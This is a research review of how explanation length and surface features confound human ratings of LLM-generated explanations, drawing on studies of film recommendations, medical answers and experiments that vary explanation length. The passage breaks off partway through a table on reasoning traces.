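# Length and sentiment confounds in human ratings of LLM-generated explanations

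## What a rating of an explanation measures

A large language model (LLM), the kind of computer program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text one small piece at a time. An explanation is text that gives reasons for an answer, prediction, recommendation or judgment. LLMs usually include one when people ask them a question, such as the reason for a film recommendation, supporting facts for a quiz answer or an argument for a moral verdict. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) had three annotators read 200 answers that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to instructions where a reason might be useful. On average, the annotators found an explanation in 64% of the answers. More than half of the explanations listed contributing factors, and more than half contained examples or other illustrations.

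Explanations have no answer key, so researchers who want to know which model or prompt explains best mostly ask people to score the explanations. People tend to give longer explanations higher scores, perhaps because longer explanations are better, or perhaps because readers take length as a sign of quality. To decide between the two, one has to know what the score measures.

### Scales and votes

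A rating is a person's score for an explanation on a stated scale. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) showed 216 people film recommendations with LLM-written explanations. The participants marked their agreement with six statements, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully agree"). Three statements covered satisfaction ("I am satisfied with the explanation"), perceived understanding ("The explanation helps me understand why I saw this recommendation") and persuasiveness ("The explanation convinces me to watch the recommended movie"). The other three covered the transparency of the system, whether the explanation would help the reader notice a wrong recommendation, and the quality of the recommendation itself.

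Trust scales differ slightly because their items are about the system rather than the explanation. One item in *Features of Explainability* (2022) is "I am confident in the app. I feel that it works well." A reader can agree with that and still think the explanation is poor.

The wording of a rating scale can favour long texts. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) defined satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and built an eight-item Explanation Satisfaction Scale to measure it. Two items concern the amount of information: whether the explanation "has sufficient detail" and whether it "seems complete". The draft also had an item on irrelevant details, the only one where agreement would have lowered the score. Hoffman and colleagues dropped it after many of the specialists who reviewed the draft found it confusing,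 so the final scale has no item for reporting that an explanation rambles.

Hoffman and colleagues then checked whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated the good ones higher, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The bad explanations were also sparse as well as partly wrong and partly irrelevant, so we can't tell from that test whether the volunteers rated them lower for their errors or for their lack of detail.

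The alternative to a scale is a pairwise vote, in which a person sees two texts together and picks the better one. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) used such votes to compare explanations by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with those by paid online workers. On a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, GPT-3's explanations won 44.8% of the votes and the workers' won 20.3%, with the rest tied. On a set of sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, the workers' explanations won by 63.6% to 24.8%. With votes, people don't have to decide what a 4 means, but a win over a terrible explanation counts as much as a win over a good one.

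Length does not settle every vote. In one of their examples, a man wearing an oven mitt is about to cook some meat, and the explanation has to show that he is cooking something to eat. GPT-3 wrote "Cooking is usually done to prepare food to eat", nine words, and two of three voters preferred it to a worker's 25. (Wiegreffe and colleagues picked the example to illustrate a GPT-3 win, so it is no guide to how often short texts win.)

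### Four things a high score might show

If an explanation gets 4 out of 5, one might conclude that it is correct, that it is faithful to how the system reached its output, that it helps the reader, or only that the reader likes it. Explanations have some of these qualities without the others more often than one might expect.

An explanation is correct if its claims are true and support the answer. Raters often cannot check this. Wardatzky and colleagues deliberately left the viewer's past films and preferences out of some of their prompts, and the model made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. Explanations from one such prompt received the highest mean rating in the study, 3.63 across the six statements. Explanations from a prompt that included the recommender's actual path from a film the viewer had watched to the recommended film received the lowest, 3.12.

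*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model". In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) use a thought experiment to show why ratings cannot capture faithfulness. If an explanation stays the same word for word, but the system behind it is replaced with another that reaches the same answer by a different process, the text convinces readers exactly as much as before but is no longer faithful. Faithfulness also differs from correctness. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can give a wrong answer along with a faithful account of the reasoning that led to it.

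Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran something close to this thought experiment. Participants judged an AI's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems and said whether the accompanying text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Some saw the reasoning trace, which the model writes before it answers. Others saw a justification that a different model had written afterwards. Participants called the trace helpful in 56.5% of cases and the justification in 83.0%. Palod and colleagues doubt that traces are faithful either, so the trace is not a gold standard. Still, it is strange that participants more often found another model's after-the-fact text helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer.

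Researchers can test directly whether an explanation helps by giving the reader a task. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. Mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a similar result with visual puzzles. After people had seen the AI's answer, adding a written explanation or a heat map raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8% compared with 49.8% before.

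Ratings do sometimes track how much an explanation helps. Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The LLM's explanations were rated highest for understanding, clarity and trust, and people who read them got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 55.5% for people who read experts' explanations and 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. Verbal logic may be a task where a written argument gives the reader something to check.

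In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Participants also rated the justification for an answer more highly when it came with an explanation.

A satisfaction item or a pairwise vote most directly measures how much people like an explanation. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favoured explanations that were longer, more detailed or seemed more informative. People can prefer something that helps them less. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people rated one of two decision aids as more helpful and more trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other. A high rating is therefore mainly evidence that people liked an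 explanation, and is evidence that it is correct, faithful or helpful only where someone has checked those qualities separately.

### Counting length

Researchers measure length in words, sentences, characters or tokens, which are the units in which an LLM reads and writes text. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI says a token of English text is about four characters or three-quarters of a word.

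An invented film, *The Salt Road*, could be recommended with three different explanations. The short one gives one reason in a single sentence. The informative one adds a sentence with a second reason that is true and that the viewer would care about. The padded one instead adds to the short one a sentence of the same length that gives the viewer no new relevant information.

| Version | Text | Words | Sentences | Characters | Tokens (estimate) |
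|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | We recommend The Salt Road because you watched three crime dramas this month. | 13 | 1 | 77 | 17–19 |
| Informative | The short version, plus: It also shares a director with Night Ferry, which you rated five stars. | 26 | 2 | 149 | 35–37 |
| Padded | The short version, plus: We selected this title for you because we believe it should please you. | 26 | 2 | 149 | 35–37 |

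The character counts include spaces and punctuation, and the token estimates come from OpenAI's two rules, which already disagree slightly.

Counts in different units can change independently. Changing "crime dramas" to "psychological thrillers" leaves the short version at 13 words but lengthens it to 88 characters. Joining the two sentences of the informative version with "and" adds a word but reduces the sentence count from two to one. In practice the counts mostly rise together, because writers usually lengthen a text by adding phrases and sentences, which add words, characters and tokens, rather than by choosing longer words. The counts still aren't interchangeable, since 100 tokens are only about 75 words.

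Each of these counts is a surface feature, a property that one can count without judging whether the text is right. The number of positive words is another. Neutral padding is hard to write, and here the padded version contains the positive word "please", which the informative version lacks.

### Why longer explanations might score higher

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is the usual summary of the link between length and ratings. It measures how closely the order of the explanations by length matches their order by rating. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means longer explanations tend to be rated neither higher nor lower. Because ρ uses only ranks, a single very long explanation cannot dominate the result.

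Wardatzky and colleagues found a ρ of 0.458 between word count and human ratings. Wiegreffe and colleagues correlated people's overall judgments of whether an explanation was acceptable with their judgments of its separate qualities. The correlations were 0.31 for grammar, 0.22 for support of the answer and 0.05 for new information. So we can't assume that raters reward extra information for its own sake, at least in those brief explanations.

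A positive ρ between length and rating can arise in three ways, and the *Salt Road* texts help to tell them apart.

Length itself may raise the rating. In a length halo, readers take a longer text as a sign of care or knowledge and score it higher regardless of what the extra words add. If the halo were the only cause of higher ratings, the padded and informative versions would get the same rating, and it would be higher than the short version's.

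Alternatively, added content may raise both length and rating. The added reason about the director makes the explanation longer and better, and readers rate it higher because it is better. The informative version would then get the highest rating, while the padded version would be rated no higher than the short one, and perhaps lower if readers find it tiresome.

The remaining possibility is that the choice of model or prompt affects both length and ratings. If one model writes long, accurate explanations and another writes short, inaccurate ones, length will correlate with ratings across their combined texts, even if it makes no difference among the texts of either model alone. In that case, the three *Salt Road* versions, all accurate and by one author, would get equal ratings. Real prompts do affect both. In the film study, the prompt with the lowest ratings also produced the shortest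 explanations, about one sentence each. Wiegreffe and colleagues raised GPT-3's share of the votes on the sentence pairs from 24.8% to 40.7% just by replacing the workers' sample explanations in the prompt with ones they wrote themselves.

All three could operate at once. If raters preferred the informative version to the padded one, and the padded one to the short one, that would suggest both a halo effect and a reward for content, although they might also have preferred the padded version to the short one because it contained the word "please".

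In the example of the accurate and inaccurate models, the model is a confounder, which is a factor that affects both variables and so produces or distorts the link between them. Added content is also a confounder if the question is how length alone affects ratings, because it increases both the word count and the rating.

The sentence about *Night Ferry* plays a different role when the question is which of two models explains better. Suppose one model earns higher ratings because it tends to include this second reason. The reason is then a mediator, a factor through which a cause has its effect, because the model supplies the reason and the reason raises the rating. A researcher who adjusts for length when comparing the models may therefore subtract part of what made one of them better.

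## How closely ratings follow length

For explanations in the narrow sense, the clearest figure comes from the film study by Wardatzky and colleagues, which found a correlation of ρ = 0.458 between word count and human ratings. This is usually called moderate. Its interpretation depends on which explanations they compared and why some were longer than others.

### Film recommendations

The recommendations came from a program that searches a knowledge graph, a network linking viewers, films, genres, actors and so on. For each recommendation, the program outputs a path through the network. One path led from a viewer to *Interstellar*, which they had watched, then to the genre "Drama Film", and then to the recommended film, *Dark Water*.

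An LLM turned this material into explanations. Wardatzky and colleagues tried 18 prompts containing different information and chose five for the human study, with 20 explanations from each. The baseline prompt contained little besides the path. The other four replaced the path with some combination of the films the viewer had watched, a note that the viewer knew nothing about recommender systems, and an instruction to make the system more transparent. All five asked for as much detail as possible in at most one short paragraph, so the researchers were not deliberately varying the length.

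Each participant saw eight explanations, all from the same prompt, so about 17 people rated each explanation. The baseline explanations had the lowest mean rating and averaged about 28 lemmas (dictionary forms of words, so this is close to a word count). The other four prompts had similar mean ratings, between 3.49 and 3.63.

Ratings also tended to rise as the texts became harder to read. The Flesch Reading Ease score is based on the average number of words per sentence and syllables per word, and a higher score means an easier text. The correlation between this score and human ratings was ρ = −0.307. Wardatzky and colleagues suggest that both people and the automatic judges in the same study prefer "denser, detailed text".

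The correlation between reading ease and ratings may partly reflect length. The baseline explanations had about 27 lemmas per sentence, and those from the prompt with the longest explanations had about 36. That prompt was not one of the five in the human study. If longer explanations also tend to have longer sentences, both word count and reading ease will correlate with ratings even if raters care about only one of them.

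The highest-rated explanations were the ones with made-up tastes and viewing histories, which counts against the idea that longer explanations scored higher because they contained more true reasons. But a sentence such as "You enjoy tense family dramas" looks like a reason whether or not it is true, and participants had little chance of spotting a false one because they were judging recommendations made for somebody else. We therefore can't tell whether they were rewarding apparent reasons or just extra words.

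Individual raters also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 across the five prompts. The correlation of 0.458 appears to use each explanation's average rating (the reported p-values fit a sample of 100), and averaging over 17 people removes much of the noise. By the Spearman–Brown formula for averaged scores, one person's rating would correlate with word count at only about 0.15 to 0.2. Length may therefore predict a group's average rating fairly well but an individual reader's rating poorly.

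### When the texts come from different sources

The 0.458 is a pooled correlation, which covers texts from several authors, models or prompts together. A within-source correlation uses only the texts from one author, model or prompt. A pooled correlation of about this size can occur even when there is no within-source correlation.

Suppose we rank 100 texts by length and again by rating, with rank 1 going to the shortest and to the lowest rated. Twenty texts from one prompt take ranks 1 to 20 on both lists. Length is unrelated to rating within those 20 and within the other 80.

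Spearman's ρ is the covariance of the two sets of ranks divided by their variance. To get the covariance, we multiply each text's distance from the average rank on one list by its distance on the other, then average the results. The average rank is 50.5. On both lists, the 20 short texts average 10.5, which is 40 below that, and the other 80 average 60.5, which is 10 above. Since the two rankings are unrelated within each group, only these group averages matter, and the covariance is 0.2 × 40² + 0.8 × 10² = 400. The variance of the ranks 1 to 100 is (100² − 1)/12 = 833.25. Dividing 400 by 833.25 gives a ρ of about 0.48.

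More generally, if a share *p* of the texts is at the bottom of both lists and the lists are otherwise unrelated, ρ is about 3*p*(1 − *p*). ρ is therefore about 0.27 when *p* is 0.1, 0.48 when *p* is 0.2 and 0.75 when *p* is 0.5.

This is an illustration, not a finding about the film study. The baseline explanations made up a fifth of the texts in that study and were the shortest and lowest rated on average. But some of them probably scored higher than some of the other explanations, and if so, the baseline alone would produce a ρ below 0.48. Length may also matter among the other 80. Even if the baseline accounts for most of the correlation, people may have disliked those explanations because the reasons they gave were thin (you watched one drama, so here is another) rather than because they were short.

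Wardatzky and colleagues don't report the correlation within each of the five prompts. They have published their code and data, so someone could drop the baseline and recompute ρ over the remaining 80 explanations. Computing ρ separately for each prompt would be a cleaner check, but with only 20 texts per prompt, a true correlation of 0.3 would usually not be statistically significant. Until someone publishes such a check, we don't know how much of the 0.458 correlation holds within a single prompt.

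The problem is well known in other kinds of evaluation. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) compares experts' scores of Russian-speaking LLMs with those of an automatic judge, and notes that pooling scores across criteria can raise the correlation (ρ) through a "Simpson-type paradox" even when the correlation within each criterion is weak.

The way researchers produce the texts sometimes makes length and quality almost inseparable. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared LLM outputs (not explanations) written to different levels of quality. The better output was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. People chose the better output 66.9% of the time, so they also chose the longer one about two-thirds of the time, and the votes alone don't show whether they were choosing quality or length.

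### Other collections of explanations

Ratings often differ widely between sources in collections of explanations. *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) collected human ratings, from one to five stars, of 3,500 explanations of answers to everyday multiple-choice questions. The explanations came from paid workers and from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The lowest-rated source had a mean of 1.89 and the highest-rated a mean of 4.32, and people wrote the explanations in both. With gaps that wide, almost any surface feature that differs between the sources will correlate with ratings in the combined set.

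Brassard and colleagues asked raters how much new information each explanation contained and whether any of it was unnecessary. They trained a statistical model to predict the overall rating from these and other judgments. New information accounted for 58% of the model's predictive power, factual accuracy for 20% and unnecessary information for 9%. The study did not test length, but these results suggest that added content could explain much of any link between length and ratings.

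It also seems to conflict with the correlation of only 0.05 that Wiegreffe and colleagues found between new information and acceptability. Pooling might partly explain this, because the ACORN sources with the most new information were also better in other ways. The pattern does not hold between every pair of sources. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5's explanations contained less new information than a carefully written human set (1.00 against 1.29 on a scale from 0 to 3) but had a slightly higher overall rating (3.20 against 3.05). Raters considered 97% of GPT-3.5's explanations well written, compared with 57% of the human ones.

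In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) counted the words and sentences in 897 explanations. GPT-4 had written them to answer "why" questions, aiming each at elementary school, high school or graduate readers. People judged which of the three levels each explanation suited, so they rated reading level rather than quality.

Belem and colleagues measured the link between length and rating with Kendall's τ, which is based on how often the longer of two texts also has the higher rating, across all pairs. Like ρ, it runs from −1 to 1, but it is usually closer to 0 on the same data. It was 0.46 for length in words and 0.38 for length in sentences. In a smaller set of 117 explanations by human writers, it was 0.15 for words and −0.07 for sentences, and neither was significant at the study's threshold of 0.01.

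Belem and colleagues point to a length bias in GPT-4's texts. The three target levels may work like the prompts in the film study. If GPT-4 writes more when asked for an advanced explanation, longer texts will seem more advanced even if readers judge the level from the vocabulary. In the human set, explanations with longer sentences seemed more advanced (τ = 0.40) but those with more sentences did not, so a researcher who counted only sentences would have missed the link.

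Raters can notice wordiness and still find a text convincing. *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025) compares explanations by an LLM and by human experts for ten rumours. The LLM's explanations scored lower for conciseness (3.76 against 4.16) but higher for informativeness (4.13 against 3.81) and persuasiveness (4.12 against 3.67). Scores for soundness were nearly the same. With ten rumours, the result is only suggestive, but a single overall rating would have combined these separate judgments.

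In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), the difference in word count between the explanations for a more sustainable option and a less sustainable one did not significantly predict which option people chose. The odds ratio was 1.24, where 1 would mean no link, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.84 to 1.84. That interval is compatible with a moderate effect, and choosing an option is different from rating its explanation. The explanations were also short, averaging 29 and 34 words in two of the study's conditions.

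Some checks for the effect of length use automatic scores instead of new human ratings. In *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025), people preferred a new system's explanations 61.5% of the time. To check whether length was responsible, the researchers regenerated every system's explanations at 30 to 40 words and automatically scored them against explanations that participants had written. The new system still scored highest. This gives some support for the quality of its content, but it doesn't show whether people would still have preferred its explanations 61.5% of the time at that length.

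### Medical answers

Medical researchers have more often separated the sources. Their raters scored answers to health questions, which may contain reasons but are not strictly explanations.

*Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* (Bulla, Scocco and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from four doctors and four chatbots to 20 questions that viewers had posted on a Brazilian YouTube channel about eye disease. Two retina specialists scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy and from 1 to 3 for completeness, without being told who had written it.

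| Source | Median words | Evaluations | Median accuracy (1–10) | Median completeness (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four doctors | 47 | 160 | 8.0 | 2 |
| Gemini | 97.5 | 40 | 8.0 | 2 |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 154.5 | 40 | 9.0 | 3 |
| Claude 3 | 194.5 | 40 | 8.0 | 3 |
| ConsensusGPT | 239.5 | 40 | 8.5 | 3 |

The word counts come from a larger set of answers by the same sources. Gemini's answers would have been longer, but Bulla and colleagues switched it to short responses when asking it to be succinct did not work.

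The correlation (ρ) between word count and accuracy was 0.36 over all 320 evaluations and 0.37 among the doctors' answers alone. For the individual chatbots it was between 0.04 and 0.19, and none of those values was significant. Because the correlation also appears among the doctors' answers, doctors writing less than chatbots can't fully explain the overall correlation. But the doctors' figure combines four doctors, who may have differed in both how much they wrote and how much care they took.

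Some of the lowest-scoring answers were short, but a rater could have marked them down simply because they didn't answer the question. One person asked what could be done for their father, who had bleeding in his eyes and kept abandoning laser treatment because it hurt. A doctor replied that a consultation would be a good idea, thanked the writer for the comment and asked them to share the channel's videos. This reply scored 1. A 14-year-old who had pointed a laser at one eye got a single sentence with advice to see an ophthalmologist, which scored 4. Long answers could also score badly. Gemini got a 5, one of its lowest scores, for a long list of factors in recovery from surgery that ended by advising the doctor on how to talk to patients.

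The chatbots' low correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With 40 evaluations, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be significant. The highest of the four, 0.19, has a rough 95% interval of −0.13 to 0.47, which includes the doctors' 0.37.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, found a similar split. They too studied answers to health questions rather than explanations, specifically replies to messages patients had sent their clinicians. Thirty volunteers rated their satisfaction with the replies from 1 to 5. The clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and the AI's averaged 1,471, or roughly 50 and 275 words by OpenAI's rules of thumb. Estimated satisfaction was 3.05 for the clinicians' replies and 3.96 for the AI's.

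Among the clinicians' replies, satisfaction was 0.23 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of length (p = 0.002). Among the AI replies, it was 0.10 higher (p = 0.16). These results don't establish that length matters only for clinicians' replies, because the difference between the two estimates could easily be chance. The p-values imply that each estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, so the difference is only about 1.3 times its own standard error.

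The strongest link between length and ratings comes from a study of medical answers, which again are not explanations in the narrow sense. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models*, Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues (2026) put 26 questions about hip replacement to five LLM-based products. Three surgeons compared the answers with a German clinical guideline and agreed on an accuracy score from 1 to 4 for each. Among answers to the same question, each doubling of the word count was associated with 16.2 times the odds of a higher score (95% interval 6.8 to 38.7), or 10.3 times the odds (3.6 to 29.7) after adjusting for which system wrote the answer.

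An odds ratio of 10.3 means that if an answer had an even chance of getting the top score, an answer twice as long from the same system would have about a 91% chance. Most of the link between length and ratings remained after adjusting for the system, which suggests that it doesn't exist only because some systems are both wordier and more accurate than others.

That leaves both added content and a length halo as possible causes. The answers were short, averaging from 32 to 78 words depending on the system, and the guideline passages averaged 28 words. In answers this short, one extra clause may make an answer match the guideline. Alalman and colleagues report that the system with the shortest answers tended to omit or simplify core recommendations. But they warn of a possible halo, since the surgeons saw the whole answer while scoring it. Because the surgeons recorded only their agreed score,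 nobody can check how much they differed beforehand.

Alalman and colleagues argue that length alone does not determine accuracy scores, because GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4o with 20% fewer words. They are probably right, but this comparison is weak evidence. By their adjusted estimate, a length difference of that size should only about double the odds of a higher score. The odds ratio between the two systems was 1.47, with an interval from 0.23 to 9.21, which is consistent with a doubling. GPT-4o mini might be a better example. It wrote nearly as many words as GPT-4 (57.5 against 62.1) but had a lower mean accuracy score (3.27 against 3.62), although that difference was not significant either.

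### Why the link may flatten in longer texts

In both the retina and the patient-message studies, the link between length and ratings was weaker among the longer AI texts than among the short human ones. If that difference isn't due to chance, one reason could be that the effect of extra words depends on the percentage they add to a text's length. A 13-word sentence doubles the length of the short *Salt Road* explanation but lengthens a 240-word answer by only about 5%.

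The patient-message results fit this idea. The standard deviation of length was 78% of the average for clinicians' replies and only 27% for AI replies. If satisfaction rises by the same amount with each doubling of length, whoever wrote the reply, and satisfaction scores are equally spread out in both groups, the clinicians' 0.23 would imply roughly 0.08 for the AI. That is close to the 0.10 that Kim, Chen and colleagues found. On this account, the AI replies were too similar in length, relative to their average, for a strong link to appear, and the effect of length doesn't change at any particular length.

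Readers may also get most of what they need from the first few sentences, since later reasons for a recommendation may only repeat earlier ones. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) reports that richer context in recommendation explanations improved people's perceptions only slightly, and that some users called certain explanations redundant or overly detailed.

People do object to very short answers. Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026), in *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, showed 224 people two answers to one question from a health forum, so these texts too were health advice and not explanations in the narrow sense. A physiotherapist wrote one answer, of about 55 words, and ChatGPT-4 wrote the other, of about 290. Participants rated how appropriate each answer's length was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the median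 was 2 for the short answer and 4 for the long one. The study can't isolate the effect of length, because the ChatGPT answer also had numbered sections and specific exercises, while the physiotherapist gave only general advice, and everyone read the physiotherapist's answer first. Still, few of these participants thought 290 words was worse than 55.

Kim, Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that the "extreme brevity" of some clinicians' replies lowered satisfaction. Their results by specialty don't fit this very well. Clinicians' replies were shortest in internal medicine, averaging 146 characters, but length had almost no link with satisfaction there (0.006). The link was 0.25 in endocrinology, where the AI replies were longest, although this was not significant (p = 0.08). If brevity were the main problem, one would expect the link to be stronger in internal medicine. These subgroups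 are small, however, with 42 to 87 ratings each.

The rating scale can also weaken the correlation between length and ratings. Bulla and colleagues suggest that the chatbots' scores varied too little for a correlation to show up. For example, the lower quartile of ChatGPT 4.0's completeness scores was 3, the maximum, so about three-quarters or more of its scores were 3. When nearly every answer already has the top score, raters can't score a longer one higher.

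## Experiments that change length and keep the answer fixed

An experiment can rule out some confounders that affect a correlation. Researchers decide which reader sees which length, usually at random, so long explanations don't systematically go with easier questions or better answers. If readers still score the long versions higher, something about those versions must be the cause.

When people rate a longer explanation higher, the cause may not be its word count, because a longer explanation of the same answer usually gives more reasons too. To isolate the effect of length itself, an experiment has to add padding that gives no new reasons. Psychologists have done this with explanations written by people, but the LLM experiments below did not.

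### Three lengths of explanation for one answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. Participants rated the answer rather than the explanation, but they had little besides the explanation to judge it by. Most had no expertise in the subjects, and when they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, they usually picked the model's answer.

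The researchers recorded the model's answer, then had the model explain it in nine versions that combined three lengths with three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"). They gave no length instruction for the long versions and asked for as few words as possible for the short ones. They removed the reasons from the shortest versions, leaving only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

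| Model and questions | People | Long (median words) | Short (median words) | Statement only (median words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 60 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 60 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 59 | 95 | 24 | 9 |

Each participant judged 40 questions, each in only one version. Across participants, each question appeared about equally often in all nine versions, so the long versions were not paired mostly with easy questions.

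Participants gave higher probabilities after long explanations than after short ones, and higher probabilities after short explanations than after bare statements. Steyvers and colleagues report the strength of the evidence for each difference as a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if there is a difference divided by their probability if there is none. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, so someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now be about 96% sure that there is a difference. For short explanations against bare statements, it was above 100. Bayes factors don't measure the size of an effect, so a Bayes factor of 25 is compatible with a small rise in confidence.

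Higher confidence would be welcome if the longer explanations also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the person was more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one.

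Suppose someone gives three right answers confidence scores of 90%, 70% and 60%, and two wrong answers 80% and 50%. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher score in four of them, so the AUC is 4/6, or about 0.67. If longer explanations led this person to add 10 points to every score, they would be more confident but no better at spotting mistakes, and the AUC would still be 0.67.

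In the experiment, a typical long explanation of 64 to 115 words helped people judge the answer no more than a nine-word sentence that gave no reasons. The average AUC was roughly 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for these bare statements. The Bayes factor for that comparison was 0.23, so the data were about four times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one.

Both AUCs are low partly because of the design. Steyvers and colleagues balanced the stated confidence across questions, so readers couldn't use "I am sure" to judge whether the answer was right. In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. When the researchers kept only the judgments where the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability, participants' AUC improved. The extra length added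 no information about correctness, but people can evidently use such information when an explanation contains it.

### What changed along with length

The long explanations contained more reasons, and sometimes better ones. For example, one question was what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together, and the answer is their velocity. GPT-3.5's long, confident explanation gives the right reason, that carts stuck together must move at the same velocity, and rules out kinetic energy and momentum because the carts have different masses. The reason in the short, confident version is that velocity is "conserved in collisions", which is false (momentum is conserved). A reader who knows some physics would be right to prefer the long version.

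Steyvers and colleagues showed that people become more confident in an answer when the model explains it at greater length, but they didn't show that padding has this effect. They suggest that participants read the explanations shallowly and relied on simple cues such as length. The AUC result fits that suggestion, because readers who weighed the extra reasons well should have gained more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. But participants may instead have read carefully and found the reasons for wrong answers convincing, since someone without the relevant knowledge can't easily tell whether a well-argued answer is right.

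The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, are also well behind current systems, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which they were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people already overestimated their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, so any further rise in confidence increased that overestimate. Extra confidence would do less harm with a model that is nearly always right, but we can't tell from this experiment whether people would react to the length of its explanations in the same way.

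### From confidence to decisions

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, tested whether more detailed explanations change people's decisions. They asked 124 people to classify short news excerpts as politically left, centre or right. The participants then saw GPT-4o's classification with an explanation and classified the excerpt again. Half got a one-sentence explanation, averaging 25 words, and the other half got three bullet points, averaging 54 words.

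People who saw the brief explanations changed their classification in 14 of 186 cases (7.5%), and people who saw the detailed ones did so in 37 of 186 (19.9%). Most changes were towards the AI's label. When participants first disagreed with the AI, they adopted its label in 15% of cases after a brief explanation and 42% after a detailed one.

These changes did not bring participants in either group closer overall to the study's reference labels, which reflect the political leaning that the website AllSides assigns to each publisher. Of the 37 changes in the detailed group, 14 moved a classification to the reference label, 14 moved one away from it, and nine replaced one non-matching label with another. Of the 14 changes in the brief group, five moved to the reference label, five moved away from it, and four were between non-matching labels.

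This result is weaker than the AUC comparison, because following the AI could hardly have helped. GPT-4o's labels matched the reference labels for only 49% of the articles, and participants' own first attempts matched 47% of the time. The reference labels are also a convention, since a publisher's political leaning may not show in an excerpt that averages 77 words.

In Wang and colleagues' study, people's confidence in their own classifications rose by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale after brief explanations and by 0.49 after detailed ones, but the difference was not significant. This need not conflict with the results of Steyvers and colleagues, who asked people how likely the AI's answer was to be right. Someone who has just changed their classification may be no more confident in the new one than they were in the old one.

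The explanations again differed in more than length. The detailed ones used bullet points, and their prompt asked for the strongest indicators of bias, such as tone or policy positions. GPT-4o also labeled the articles in separate runs for the two formats, and the labels differed for 8 of the 60 articles. Leaving out those articles made little difference, lowering the odds ratio for a switch with detailed explanations from 3.23 to 2.94.

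The detailed group also started less confident (5.11 against 5.48), which may have made its members easier to sway, although the analysis adjusted for this. With only 51 switches, the 95% interval for the odds ratio of 3.23 runs from 1.47 to 7.11. We can be fairly sure that the detailed explanations changed more minds, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### When the extra words argue against the answer

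More text does not always increase agreement. Palod and colleagues studied reasoning traces and after-the-fact justifications with five groups of 25 people. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, to difficult exam problems, and each group saw a different kind of text with the answers.

| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
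|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
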